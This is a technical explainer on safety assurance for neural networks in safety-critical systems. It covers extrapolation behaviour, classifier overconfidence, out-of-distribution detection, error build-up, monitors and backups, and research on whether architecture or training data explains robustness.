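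Expert routing, also known as mixture of experts, is common in large language models. A small part of the network sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Suppose there are eight experts, each on its own processor, and 64 tokens each go to two of them. If the tokens spread evenly, every expert handles 16. If all the tokens go to the same two, those experts handle 64 each and take four times as long, even though the total number of multiplications is the same.

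In a mixture-of-experts network, developers can limit how many tokens each expert processes and let the excess tokens skip it. This bounds processing time but can change the output. If the computer processes several requests together, one request may fill an expert's capacity and change the output for another. To prevent this, a safety-critical product should process each request alone or reserve enough capacity for the worst case.

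Running time is hardest to bound for token-by-token generation, because the network's output determines when it stops. Each new token also attends to all earlier ones. Even if the software stores their keys and values, an answer of 100 tokens takes 5,050 attention scores per attention operation, and one of 1,000 tokens takes 500,500. A maximum length gives a firm time limit but may cut off the answer before the important part. If the product only needs to choose from a fixed list, such as five advisories, a network that scores all the options in one run avoids the problem.

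## Characterising behaviour in unexpected conditions

A proof or test result applies only to the inputs it covers, and a product in service will eventually receive others. The network's architecture partly determines its output for those inputs, but the right response depends on why each input is unusual.

### Four kinds of unexpected input

The IET sorts a model's possible inputs into four "domain spaces". The input space contains everything the software can accept, and the operational space contains what the model may receive in its intended use. The failure space contains inputs that arise when another part of the system fails, and the adversarial space contains those that an attacker might supply. For a runway detector with a daylight-only operating domain, these spaces suggest four kinds of unexpected input:

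| Kind | Example | Space | What helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but valid case | Snow covers half the runway | Operational | More training and test data for such cases |
| Condition outside the operating domain | An approach at night | Input, but not operational | Detection and a fallback |
| Faulty sensor data | The camera repeats an old frame | Failure | Sensor checks |
| Deliberate attack | Someone paints false runway markings | Adversarial | Security measures and a second type of sensor |

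An out-of-distribution input is unlike the training data but may be within the operating domain. If the training images contain no snow, the snowy runway is out of distribution, but the detector still has to find it. Software that rejected every unfamiliar image would fail here. The repeated frame, by contrast, looks normal, so no analysis of the image will reveal the fault, but a check of the time stamps will.

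The IET warns that removing apparently anomalous data before training can delete rare cases and examples of attacks.

### How activation functions shape extrapolation

The example network, y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), has an operating domain in which both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and its output never exceeds 1 there. If x2 is 0 and x1 is greater than 1, both hidden units are active and the output is x1 + (x1 − 1). A faulty sensor that reports x1 = 10 when x2 is 0 therefore produces an output of 19.

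Tanh is a smooth activation function whose output always lies between −1 and 1. If it replaces ReLU and the weights stay the same, the network's output is tanh(t) + tanh(t − 1), which is below 2 for every t.

| t | Output with ReLU | Output with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 19 | just below 2 |
| 100 | 199 | just below 2 |

A bounded output can still be wrong. If the true quantity is 2t − 1, the tanh network is wrong by 17 at t = 10 and by 197 at t = 100. If the true quantity levels off, the ReLU network is wrong instead. Other software can at least easily reject an absurd value such as 19, but it can miss a wrong value near the normal range.

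In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved that along a ray (a straight line outwards from the origin), a ReLU network of any fixed depth and width approaches a linear function, and a tanh network approaches a constant. So neither can continue a repeating signal, such as a yearly temperature cycle. They proposed using the activation x + sin²(x) instead. A network that used it continued a sine wave at the right frequency, with a small error in its height.

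#### Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, and each is convex, so a ray that leaves a region can never re-enter it. The ray must therefore eventually stay in one region, but this argument does not show how far out that happens.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that, along a ray, the slope of the output of certain ReLU networks quickly approaches a final value. At distance t, the slope differs from that value by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The theorem covers networks with two layers of weights, trained with squared error in an idealised setting of infinite width, random starting values and infinitely small training steps.

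This happens because of the biases. At distance t from the origin in direction v, a hidden unit with weights w and bias b has the sum t(w·v) + b. When t is large, the bias can affect whether the unit is active only if w·v is close to zero. If the weights and biases have the same random spread, the share of units that will still switch on or off further out is arctan(1/t)/π, which is 25% at t = 1, 3.2% at t = 10 and 0.3% at t = 100. Only these units can still bend the output. In the idealised setting, training changes only how much each random unit contributes, so the same shares apply to the trained network.

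Real networks behaved similarly in tests. Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to outputs beyond the training range, and the lines explained more than 99% of the variation for networks of various depths and widths.

Linear extrapolation can be dangerous when the true relationship is curved. A vehicle that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. A ReLU network trained on speeds up to 30 metres per second may fit the curve well in that range and then continue along the tangent at 30. At 50 metres per second, it would predict a stopping distance of 210 metres, but the vehicle needs 250.

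If engineers know the form of the curve, they can supply v² as an input, so that the network only has to learn a straight line. Xu and colleagues recommend building known non-linearities into the inputs or the architecture in this way. They also proved that ReLU networks extrapolate linear functions correctly if there is enough training data and it extends in every direction from the origin. Training data that omits some combinations of features, such as camels outside deserts, does not meet this condition.

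#### Bounding the output with layer normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides the result by their standard deviation. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025), Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne proved that one such step anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected network bounds its expected output for all inputs. They also trained small networks to predict a structural property of proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on larger proteins. With normalisation, the networks explained 50% of the variation, compared with 31% without it and 27% for XGBoost, a boosted-tree program. Within the training range, all the methods explained about 60%.

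The result that Ziomek and colleagues call a certificate of safety covers an average over random starting values, so it does not certify a single finished network. Engineers can calculate a limit on the output of a network whose weights are frozen. After normalisation, each of n values must lie between −√(n − 1) and √(n − 1), or within about 11.3 of zero for 128 units. If no skip connection bypasses this step, interval arithmetic on the later layers gives a firm limit on the output. This limit may be loose, and Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that a stable output can still be wrong, for instance when the true trend continues linearly.

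### Why classifiers can be confidently wrong

A classifier usually gives each class a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the output of the example network is the score for "fault" and the score for "normal" is always 1. On the inputs (t, 0), the "fault" score minus the "normal" score is 2t − 2, which gives "fault" a probability of 50% at t = 1, 88% at t = 2 and 99.97% at t = 5. The probability of "fault" keeps rising as the input moves away from everything in the training data.

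Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a classifier's confidence approaches 100% along almost every ray. The theorem applies to any piecewise linear classifier, including ReLU networks with convolution, skip connections and pooling. It requires that no two class scores have identical slopes in the outer regions, which is almost always true of a normally trained network. Every ray eventually stays within one linear region, where each class score changes linearly. The gap between the score with the largest slope and the others therefore grows without limit, and softmax converts this gap into a probability approaching 100%.

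Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only makes the probability rise more slowly. Radial basis function networks instead give every class nearly the same probability far from the training data, because their units output almost zero there.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values are bounded, so Hein and colleagues also tested image classifiers. They multiplied images of random noise by the smallest factor that produced 99.9% confidence, then moved the pixels back into the valid range. On four standard image datasets, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still gave a confidence above 95%.

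#### Remedies and contrary evidence

One remedy is to train the network to assign equal probability to every class when given a noise image. Hein and colleagues strengthened this method by searching near each noise image for the one on which the network was most confident, then training on that image instead. This made high confidence on noise much rarer with little effect on ordinary accuracy, but the theorem still applies to the retrained network.

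Other remedies change how the classifier computes its probabilities. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) presents a joint classifier that provably loses confidence far from the training data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) replaces the fixed weights of the last layer with a Gaussian distribution and averages over it. Far from the training data, the average score and its uncertainty grow at the same rate, so the confidence levels off before it reaches 100%. But it may level off at a high value, and *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) notes that such networks can still be overconfident.

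Ordinary unfamiliar images are less of a problem than the theorem suggests. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues tested convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs usually drifted towards a single cautious answer, the best prediction that can be made without using the input. The values in the later layers became smaller, so the network's fixed biases increasingly determined the output.

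Engineers can use this drift to make a network abstain. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for a blind guess is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network that drifts towards the cautious answer will abstain.

Neural networks tend to drift toward cautious predictions on unfamiliar inputs, but researchers cannot say exactly when this will happen, and it did not happen for adversarial inputs. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) shows a standard convolutional network that misread a rotated handwritten 8 with 99.95% confidence. A safety case therefore can't rely on this tendency.

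### Errors that build up over time

Some networks use their own previous output, or a stored state, as part of the next input. Errors then carry over from one step to the next. If each step adds an error of at most ε and L is the Lipschitz constant of the step, then

E(n+1) ≤ L · E(n) + ε

where E(n) is the error after n steps. For ε = 0.001, the limit after 100 steps is about 0.01 if L is 0.9, 0.1 if L is 1, and 138 if L is 1.1. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) analyses networks that simulate physical systems in this way. It explains that a chaotic system forces L above 1, so further training can reduce the error but not stop its geometric growth.

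A recurrent network that receives a new reading at every step has the same problem with errors in its stored state. Keeping L below 1 makes old errors fade, but it also makes useful old information fade.

Errors can also grow for a while in a system that is stable in the long run, as *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts* (2026) points out. Suppose a network has two errors, a and b. At each step, a becomes 0.9a + b and b becomes 0.9b. If a starts at 0 and b at 1, a climbs to almost 3.9 after nine or ten steps before both errors shrink towards zero. A monitor with a limit of 3 would trip, and a test of five steps would miss the peak.

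Short tests can also favour the wrong design. *Autoregressive One-Step Generative Modeling for Dynamical System Forecasting* (2026) compared networks that predict the next frame of a simulation from the previous ones. Established designs had lower errors for the first few frames, but the new design, MeLISA, was better over longer runs. One established design could not run stably for 320 frames, the length of the simulations in the dataset. MeLISA remained stable for 9,998 frames and produced plausible frames, although these may still be inaccurate.

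### Sequences longer than those in training

A recurrent network can accept a sequence of any length, but a long sequence may produce stored states that never occurred in training. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) proposes this "unexplored states hypothesis" to explain why recurrent language models perform worse on texts longer than those they were trained on. In its tests, models trained on longer texts were less affected.

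How a transformer represents position strongly affects its behaviour on inputs longer than those in training. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) trained small transformers to copy the token from three places earlier in sequences of up to 16 tokens. At 48 tokens, accuracy was still 100% with rotary encoding, which represents relative distances, but fell to 37% with a learned code for each absolute position. The network with learned codes still worked at the first 16 positions, a third of the sequence, but its accuracy was close to chance at the rest because training had never adjusted the codes for those positions.

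A suitable encoding does not solve every task. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) tested transformers at about ten times their maximum training length. With training sequences of up to 51 symbols and test sequences of 511, average accuracy was 100% on the First task, 83% on Majority and, depending on the transformer variant, 60% or 85% on Index.

Longer training sequences also help. In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025), the error on two synthetic tasks levelled off as test sequences grew, at a lower value for transformers trained on longer sequences. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) found that repeating the same layers extended the range over which networks could track a changing state, while making an ordinary transformer larger brought no comparable gain. Accuracy still approached chance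 on much longer sequences.

Published ranges of input length may describe an unusually good training run. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) compares nine position encodings, training each configuration from five random starts and reporting the longest range any of the five reaches. This is a reasonable way to study what an architecture can do, but a product contains one trained network, which may not reach that range. Engineers should test that network at the longest input they intend to allow and have the software reject or split anything longer.

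### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector calculates a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Detectors use different information, so the amount of access they need varies.

| What the detector reads | Typical score | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The input | Distance from the permitted range or from the training data | The input and a description of the domain or data |
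| The output | Highest class probability | The probabilities, not just the chosen class |
| Inner layers | Distance from the inner values of training examples | Inner values and training data |
| Several networks or repeated runs | Disagreement between their answers | Several trained networks, or the ability to switch units off at random |

A range check is often the best start for a network with a few physical inputs. In the example, it would reject t = 10 before the network runs. It does not work for photographs, because every pixel value in an unfamiliar picture can be valid. If a supplier provides only the chosen class, engineers can check the inputs but cannot use any of the other scores.

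Reading the highest class probability is simple, but it fails when the classifier is confidently wrong. Hein and colleagues measured this by setting a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary test images. The table shows how many unfamiliar or altered images a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, then accepted:

| Images | Accepted after normal training | Accepted after training on worst-case noise |
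|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 78% | 12% |
| Similar photographs of other objects | 72% | 71% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 1% |
| Test images altered to cause errors | 100% | 59% |

The detector improved most on images like those used in its extra training. It barely improved on similar photographs of other objects, which a camera in service may be more likely to encounter. These results date from 2018, but newer methods have not removed the difficulty.

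In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) tested four neural-network methods designed to express uncertainty, including groups of networks and repeated runs with some units switched off. All four gave reasonably accurate probabilities on ordinary test data, but none consistently became less certain far from the training data. The study used only three artificial datasets, and the researchers warn against generalising from it. The results are still a good reason to test any such method before relying on it.

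A detector that measures disagreement within a group of networks can fail because the networks extrapolate in the same way. If the score gap is 2t − 2 in one network and 3t − 2 in another, both give the same class more than 99.9% probability at t = 5. The detector finds almost no disagreement, although the input is far outside both networks' training data.

Accurate probabilities on ordinary data do not prevent this. Grefsrud and colleagues explain why with a simple estimate of the probability of a class:

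(s + α) / (N + 2α)

where s is the number of examples of that class among N observations and α controls how cautious the estimate is. After a single observation, α = 0 gives a probability of 100%, while α = 1 gives 67%. After 1,000 observations, the choice hardly matters. Standard accuracy checks mostly use regions with plenty of data, so they cannot show whether a method is cautious where there is none.

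False alarms limit the usefulness of even a good detector. A threshold that accepts 95% of normal images rejects about 1.5 frames per second from a camera that records 30. If one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches 90% of those, fewer than 2% of its alarms are genuine. Requiring several alarms in a row would help if false alarms were independent, but neighbouring frames are often nearly identical.

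### When to use limits or a backup

The Safety Critical Systems Club sets the objective that a system should tolerate inputs in operation that are inconsistent with its training inputs. One way to do this is to detect such inputs, but engineers can sometimes make the system safe without detecting them.

An output limit is enough if every permitted output is safe. The IET expects many systems to need a rule-based protective layer that keeps an AI component within safe limits. For example, a controller might let a network adjust a pump's speed by at most 2%, if the plant is safe throughout that range. The limit works for all four kinds of unexpected input, but engineers also have to consider repeated outputs, because 20 increases of 2% in a row would raise the speed by almost 49%.

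Limiting a network's outputs does not help when a wrong answer is also a valid output. All five ACAS Xu advisories are valid outputs, but issuing one at the wrong moment can cause a collision. Such systems need an independent backup, or a monitor that can detect when to switch to one. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so the backup has to keep it flying safely.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide monitoring among guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, and add recovery actions. An environmental guard could detect nightfall from a clock and a light sensor, and a health guard could detect the repeated camera frame. Neither needs access to the neural network. Engineers will not foresee every cause of dangerous outputs, but a behaviour guard can catch those whose cause nobody predicted. The University of York's *Identifying machine learning deviations*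 asks developers to identify potential sources of deviation, but its practical guidance still reads "To be determined".

A backup helps most when it shares as little as possible with the network. If each fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million. If one in ten of the network's failures has a cause that also disables the backup, such as ice on a shared camera, both fail about once in 10,000. A second network with a different architecture but the same camera would not remove that cause, whereas a simple radar might.

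## How much of a network's behaviour its architecture explains

Proofs, timing limits and detectors all depend partly on the layers inside a network, which is why safety engineers care about the choice of architecture. The case for a well-understood one rests on three premises:

1. An architecture limits which functions a network can compute.
2. What engineers know about a family of networks carries over to the one they have trained.
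3. A network that engineers have characterised better leaves fewer dangerous failures undiscovered.

The premises need separate evidence, because a limit on what a network could compute may reveal little about what it has learned.

### What an architecture rules out

Limits on what a network can compute are mathematical facts. The earlier example network has two hidden ReLU units, so its output can bend at most twice along any straight line through its inputs, and training cannot make it follow a zigzag with three bends. Some limits, such as the fixed window of a temporal convolution, are directly useful for safety.

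Most safety requirements concern behaviour that the architecture does not determine. If a developer trains ResNet-50 to sort runway images into "clear" and "blocked" but accidentally swaps the labels, the resulting network has the same layers and running time as one trained on correct labels, but it misclassifies almost every image.

As networks grow, their architecture also places fewer limits on the functions they can represent. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, point out that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can in theory fit most functions of interest, but in practice it performs worse than a deep network with no more parameters. The architecture of a large network therefore matters more because it affects which functions training tends to find than because it rules some functions out.

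### One architecture, many trained networks

Training the same architecture twice can produce different weights. Suppose a single unit estimates a temperature from two sensors as y = w1x1 + w2x2. The sensors always agree in the training data, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input. Because the inputs are equal, both weights change by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its random starting value.

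| Starting weights | Weights after training | Output if both sensors read 1 | Output if the second sensor fails and reads 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and −0.1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| −0.2 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

The two networks share an architecture, a dataset and a training procedure, and no test with working sensors can tell them apart.

A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) identifies this as a key reason networks fail in real use. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. The copies scored almost the same on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but their scores diverged on corrupted ones.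 The study also covers networks that examine retinas and skin, a language model, and recurrent networks that predict kidney injury. It concludes that a stress test result applies to the trained network tested, not to every network with the same architecture.

Networks that perform equally well on familiar data can differ greatly on new data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained models to find tumour tissue on slides from several hospitals, then tested them on slides from another hospital with different staining and imaging. Models that were right on 95% of the familiar slides ranged from about 50% at the new hospital, no better than a coin toss, to 95%. The spread remained when the researchers averaged the results for each type of model over ten training runs, so the random seed was not the only cause. Strong data augmentation considerably reduced the spread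 but did not remove it.

A theorem about a family of networks applies to every network in the family. For example, ReLU networks eventually extrapolate in straight lines, and this holds for all 50 copies of ResNet-50 up to the final conversion of scores into probabilities. A stress test of one copy is much weaker evidence about the other 49, so developers who retrain a network have to repeat the test. They can also train several copies and keep the one that performs best under stress, provided that they run the final test on data they didn't use to choose it.

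### Accuracy and training data explain more

Networks that are more accurate on ordinary images are usually also more accurate on changed ones, so a fair comparison of robustness has to allow for ordinary accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, do this with a quantity they call effective robustness:

ρ = a₂ − β(a₁)

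Here a₁ is a network's accuracy on ordinary images, a₂ is its accuracy on changed images, and β(a₁) is the typical accuracy on changed images for networks with the same a₁. If networks that score 80% on ordinary images typically score 68% on changed images, one that scores 70% on changed images instead has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks in 213 conditions. They estimated β from 78 standard networks, ranging from AlexNet to the much newer EfficientNet. One test used ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on these photographs almost perfectly, with an r² that rounds to 1.00. On ObjectNet, which shows objects from varied viewpoints against random backgrounds, r² was 0.95. Changing the architecture could change both ordinary accuracy and accuracy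 on the new data, but it rarely made a network more accurate on the new data than β predicted from its ordinary accuracy.

Most techniques designed to improve robustness also failed to lift networks above the line. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which gave small and uneven gains. A network trained on 11,000 classes of images instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points. Variety seems to matter more than quantity, because training on random subsets of ImageNet, some as small as one thirty-second of the full set, lowered accuracy without changing effective robustness.

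Miller and colleagues extended the comparison to more than 3,000 trained models, including older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests. On satellite images from later years, r² was 0.98. A simple model explains how such different methods can end up on one line. Suppose the examples of two classes form clouds of points with the same spread, centred on opposite sides of the origin. A linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin has the accuracy

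a₁ = Φ(m)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and m is the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary, divided by the spread. If new conditions multiply the distance between the centres by α and the spread by γ, the accuracy becomes

a₂ = Φ(αm/γ)

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier's accuracy drops from 90% to 82%, or from 95% to 88%. These drops do not depend on how the classifier was built. The new conditions may also move the centres in a random direction, but this has almost no effect if the data have many dimensions. The rule fails for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can choose the direction that harms a particular classifier most.

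Some accidental changes also break the pattern. When Miller and colleagues added noise to small photographs, r² was 0.44 if the noise was independent and random, but 0.93 if it had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that the relationship can become nearly inverse when models memorise noisy data that also contain irrelevant features. A team that suspects errors in its labels should therefore not assume that its most accurate network is also its most robust.

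The clearest evidence for the influence of data comes from CLIP, a family of OpenAI models trained on images and their accompanying text. Typical ImageNet networks lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, but CLIP models lose about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested several possible causes of this difference in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet images and trained some networks on the images with these captions and others on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both kinds showed roughly the same relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted test sets such as ImageNetV2, so learning from language did not itself make the networks more robust.

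In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues trained a vision transformer on about 15 million varied Flickr photographs without a language model, using captions only to find class names for some of the images. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on changed images. CLIP training on the same collection gave 37.9% and 19.9%. Both networks were more robust for their accuracy than networks trained on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues conclude that the more diverse training images were the main cause of CLIP's robustness, and cite earlier tests by CLIP's developers in which architecture and size had no effect on that robustness.

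Architecture still affects ordinary accuracy in all these studies, but it is much easier to inspect than data. The MLEAP project for EASA identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether a dataset is complete and representative, and none of the methods it tested could isolate even a few of them.

### Are transformers more robust than convolutional networks?

By 2021, several studies had concluded that vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that the comparisons were unfair, because they typically set ResNet-50 against a differently trained transformer with more than three times as many parameters. Bai and colleagues instead used DeiT-S, a transformer slightly smaller than ResNet-50, and trained both networks for 100 passes through ImageNet. ResNet-50 reached an ordinary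 accuracy of 76.9%, and DeiT-S reached 76.8%.

Differences in training and activation function explained the transformer's advantage against attacks. When an attacker pasted textured patches onto the images, DeiT-S classified 47.7% of them correctly and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. But DeiT-S had trained on heavily augmented images, and ResNet-50 reached 52.4% when trained with two of the same augmentation methods. Against small changes spread over the whole image, ResNet-50 caught up once both networks had trained on attacked images and used the same activation function.

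Bai and colleagues searched for the best way to train ResNet-50, but a gap remained on unfamiliar images. They also tried distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | Accuracy on stylised images | Error score on corrupted images (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual training | 3.2% | 8.3% | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50, best training found | 6.3% | 10.8% | 52.3 |
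| ResNet-50, imitating DeiT-S | 5.2% | 9.8% | 54.2 |
| DeiT-S | 12.2% | 13.0% | 48.0 |
| DeiT-S, imitating ResNet-50 | 10.9% | 11.9% | 49.3 |

Bai and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the transformer's attention-based design. ImageNet-A is a poor basis for that conclusion, because it contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. After longer training, DeiT-S and the larger ResNet-101, which had similar ordinary accuracy, differed by only 1.6 points on ImageNet-A. But the transformer also did better on stylised and corrupted images, where this selection cannot explain the results.

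Pinto and colleagues objected to matching the networks' training, because shorter training and fewer regularisation methods had made DeiT perform worse than it could. The result was therefore of limited use to someone who wants the best available network. They instead let each family keep its own training methods and compared newer designs, nearly all pre-trained on the same large image collection. The table shows some of their results. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. The last column gives the chance that a network is less certain about a randomly chosen unfamiliar image than about a randomly chosen ordinary one.

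| Network | Type | Ordinary accuracy | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Detection of unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-XL | Convolution | 86.6% | 66.0% | 61.1% | 90.0% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 85.8% | 64.2% | 59.5% | 87.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 84.4% | 61.5% | 47.1% | 90.6% |
| BiT-R101x3 | Older convolution | 78.2% | 47.0% | 27.1% | 77.3% |

The best convolutional network was ahead in three of the four columns, and the ranking on changed images follows ordinary accuracy. No network was best in every test, and Pinto and colleagues declare no clear winner. BiT's low figures are partly due to how the input images were prepared. With different preparation, BiT-R101x3 scored 53.1% on ImageNet-A instead of 27.1%, a larger change than most of the differences between architectures.

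Pinto and colleagues also found a weakness that both families share. They joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, so that during training either part was enough to identify the class. Randomising the photographs after training left accuracy above 95% for all 13 networks, but randomising the digits reduced it to about 50%, which is chance. The transformers relied on the easier clue even though attention can connect every part of an image.

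Other work has since separated attention from the rest of the transformer's design. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) added several transformer features other than attention to ResNet, and the resulting convolutional network was at least as robust as a transformer of similar size. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) reports that robustness did not change when experiments altered the structure of a transformer's attention by up to half as much as it differs between two training methods.

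Transformers still do well in some recent comparisons. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) finds that they tend to rely on more robust features, although the best convolutional networks can be comparably robust. It also finds no correlation between robustness and the number of parameters. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests models on images altered by gradually increasing amounts, the convolutional ConvNeXt beat a standard vision transformer of similar size. DeiT3, a transformer with a modern training recipe, beat ConvNeXt despite lower accuracy on unaltered images. VMamba, which is neither a convolutional network nor a transformer, did better than convolutional networks and most transformers of similar size trained on the same data, though DeiT3 came close. The rankings also changed with the type and strength of the alteration.

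As of 2026, therefore, a family's reputation for robustness is a poor reason to choose a transformer or a convolutional network. A project can instead compare networks itself on the changes it expects. *Drift Happens* (2026), which studies changes over time, has a good design to copy. It tests four families of networks at three sizes each, along with nine pre-trained networks, so readers are less likely to mistake an effect of size for an effect of architecture.

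### Pretrained models with secret training data

A supplier may publish a network's architecture and weights but keep the training data secret, as OpenAI did with the 400 million images used to train CLIP. Engineers can run, time and analyse such a network, but they cannot inspect its training data. Fang and colleagues attribute most of CLIP's robustness to the data it was trained on.

A network's training dataset does not fully explain its robustness. Taori and colleagues tested two networks trained using JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million images. One had an effective robustness of 1.1 points on changed images and the other had −0.2, so the training method or the architecture must also have played a part.

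Adapting a pretrained network to a new task can change its robustness. When Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet networks on small photographs and satellite images, the networks became more accurate but stayed on the same line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy as networks trained from scratch. For wildlife cameras in new places, they followed a different line, which also depended on the strength of weight decay. Fang and colleagues cite a study in which effective robustness fell almost continuously during fine-tuning. A supplier's robustness figures for the original network may therefore be wrong for the adapted one.

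The supplier's secret training images may also include public test images, so engineers should test the adapted network on their own recordings, preferably ones made after the supplier finished training. The recordings should include the conditions that matter most for safety, since nobody outside the supplier can check whether the original data covered them.

### When the easier network to analyse is less accurate

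A network that engineers can analyse well may also make more mistakes. If r is the rate of dangerous failures before analysis and d is the share of them that engineers find and prevent, the rate that remains is

r(1 − d)

Suppose one network is easier to analyse and another is more accurate:

| Network | Dangerous failures per million uses | Share found and prevented | Failures that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
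| Easier to analyse | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| More accurate | 30 | 50% | 15 |

The more accurate network is safer here, although engineers understand it less well. If it started with 50 failures per million instead of 30, 25 would remain and the other network would be safer. In practice, engineers can estimate r from tests, but they can only guess d, because nobody can count undiscovered failures.

This uncertainty is a reason to prefer the network that is easier to analyse. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* draws on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where a decision maker knows the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they do not. It describes safety assurance as an effort to at least learn the probabilities when certainty is impossible. An assessor could reasonably prefer a network with a known rate of 20 failures per million to one whose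 rate might be 5 or 500.

The preference makes sense only if the analysis covers the failures that matter. Most proofs about image networks cover only small pixel changes. Taori and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between resistance to attacks that make such changes and effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so these proofs are weak evidence of how a network will perform on photographs from a new source.

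Training networks to resist attacks can also reduce their accuracy. Taori and colleagues measured how often networks were right on the worst of several neighbouring video frames. Networks trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, meaning they lost less accuracy than expected. But the ResNet-50 versions were still 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than an ordinary ResNet-50, because they were less accurate to begin with.

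The choice of activation function can create the same conflict. ReLU suits verifiers, whereas GELU, the usual choice in transformers, is a smooth curve:

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on attacked images, once with ReLU and once with GELU. GELU raised accuracy under a strong set of attacks from 26.4% to 35.5% and slightly improved ordinary accuracy. A team that chose ReLU to make proofs easier would give up this gain, and ResNet-50 is so large that many of the proofs might never finish. The case for ReLU is stronger for networks as small as those in ACAS Xu, because verifiers can prove or disprove useful properties of them within minutes.

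### What the choice of layers still decides

Underspecification weakens the argument from family resemblance, but it also makes analysis more valuable. Held-out tests could not distinguish the two temperature networks, whereas an engineer can see from their weights which one depends mostly on the second sensor. For a larger ReLU network, an engineer can use a verifier to check what happens when that sensor fails. If the architecture includes a layer that no verifier supports, engineers cannot run this check on any network that training might produce.

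Timing depends even less on training. All 50 copies of ResNet-50 perform the same operations, so a careful analysis of the slowest case on the product's hardware remains useful after retraining. Any limit the architecture imposes regardless of the weights, such as a cap on the output or a fixed window of past readings, also still holds after retraining.

The layers also affect what a monitor can observe. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden ReLU units, so a monitor could record which are active as a pattern of 300 ones and zeros. It could then raise an alarm when the pattern differs greatly from every pattern in the training data. Units with smooth activation functions have no natural on and off states, so a monitor would need to use their values directly or apply thresholds that engineers choose.

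A project can use these advantages without accepting a dangerous loss of accuracy. It can first set the performance the product needs, including in the changed conditions it is likely to meet, and then choose the easiest network to analyse that meets those requirements. If only a large, poorly understood network passes, the safety case has to rely more on conventional limits and backups around it. If those cannot make its failures tolerable, the project should not use the network for that function.

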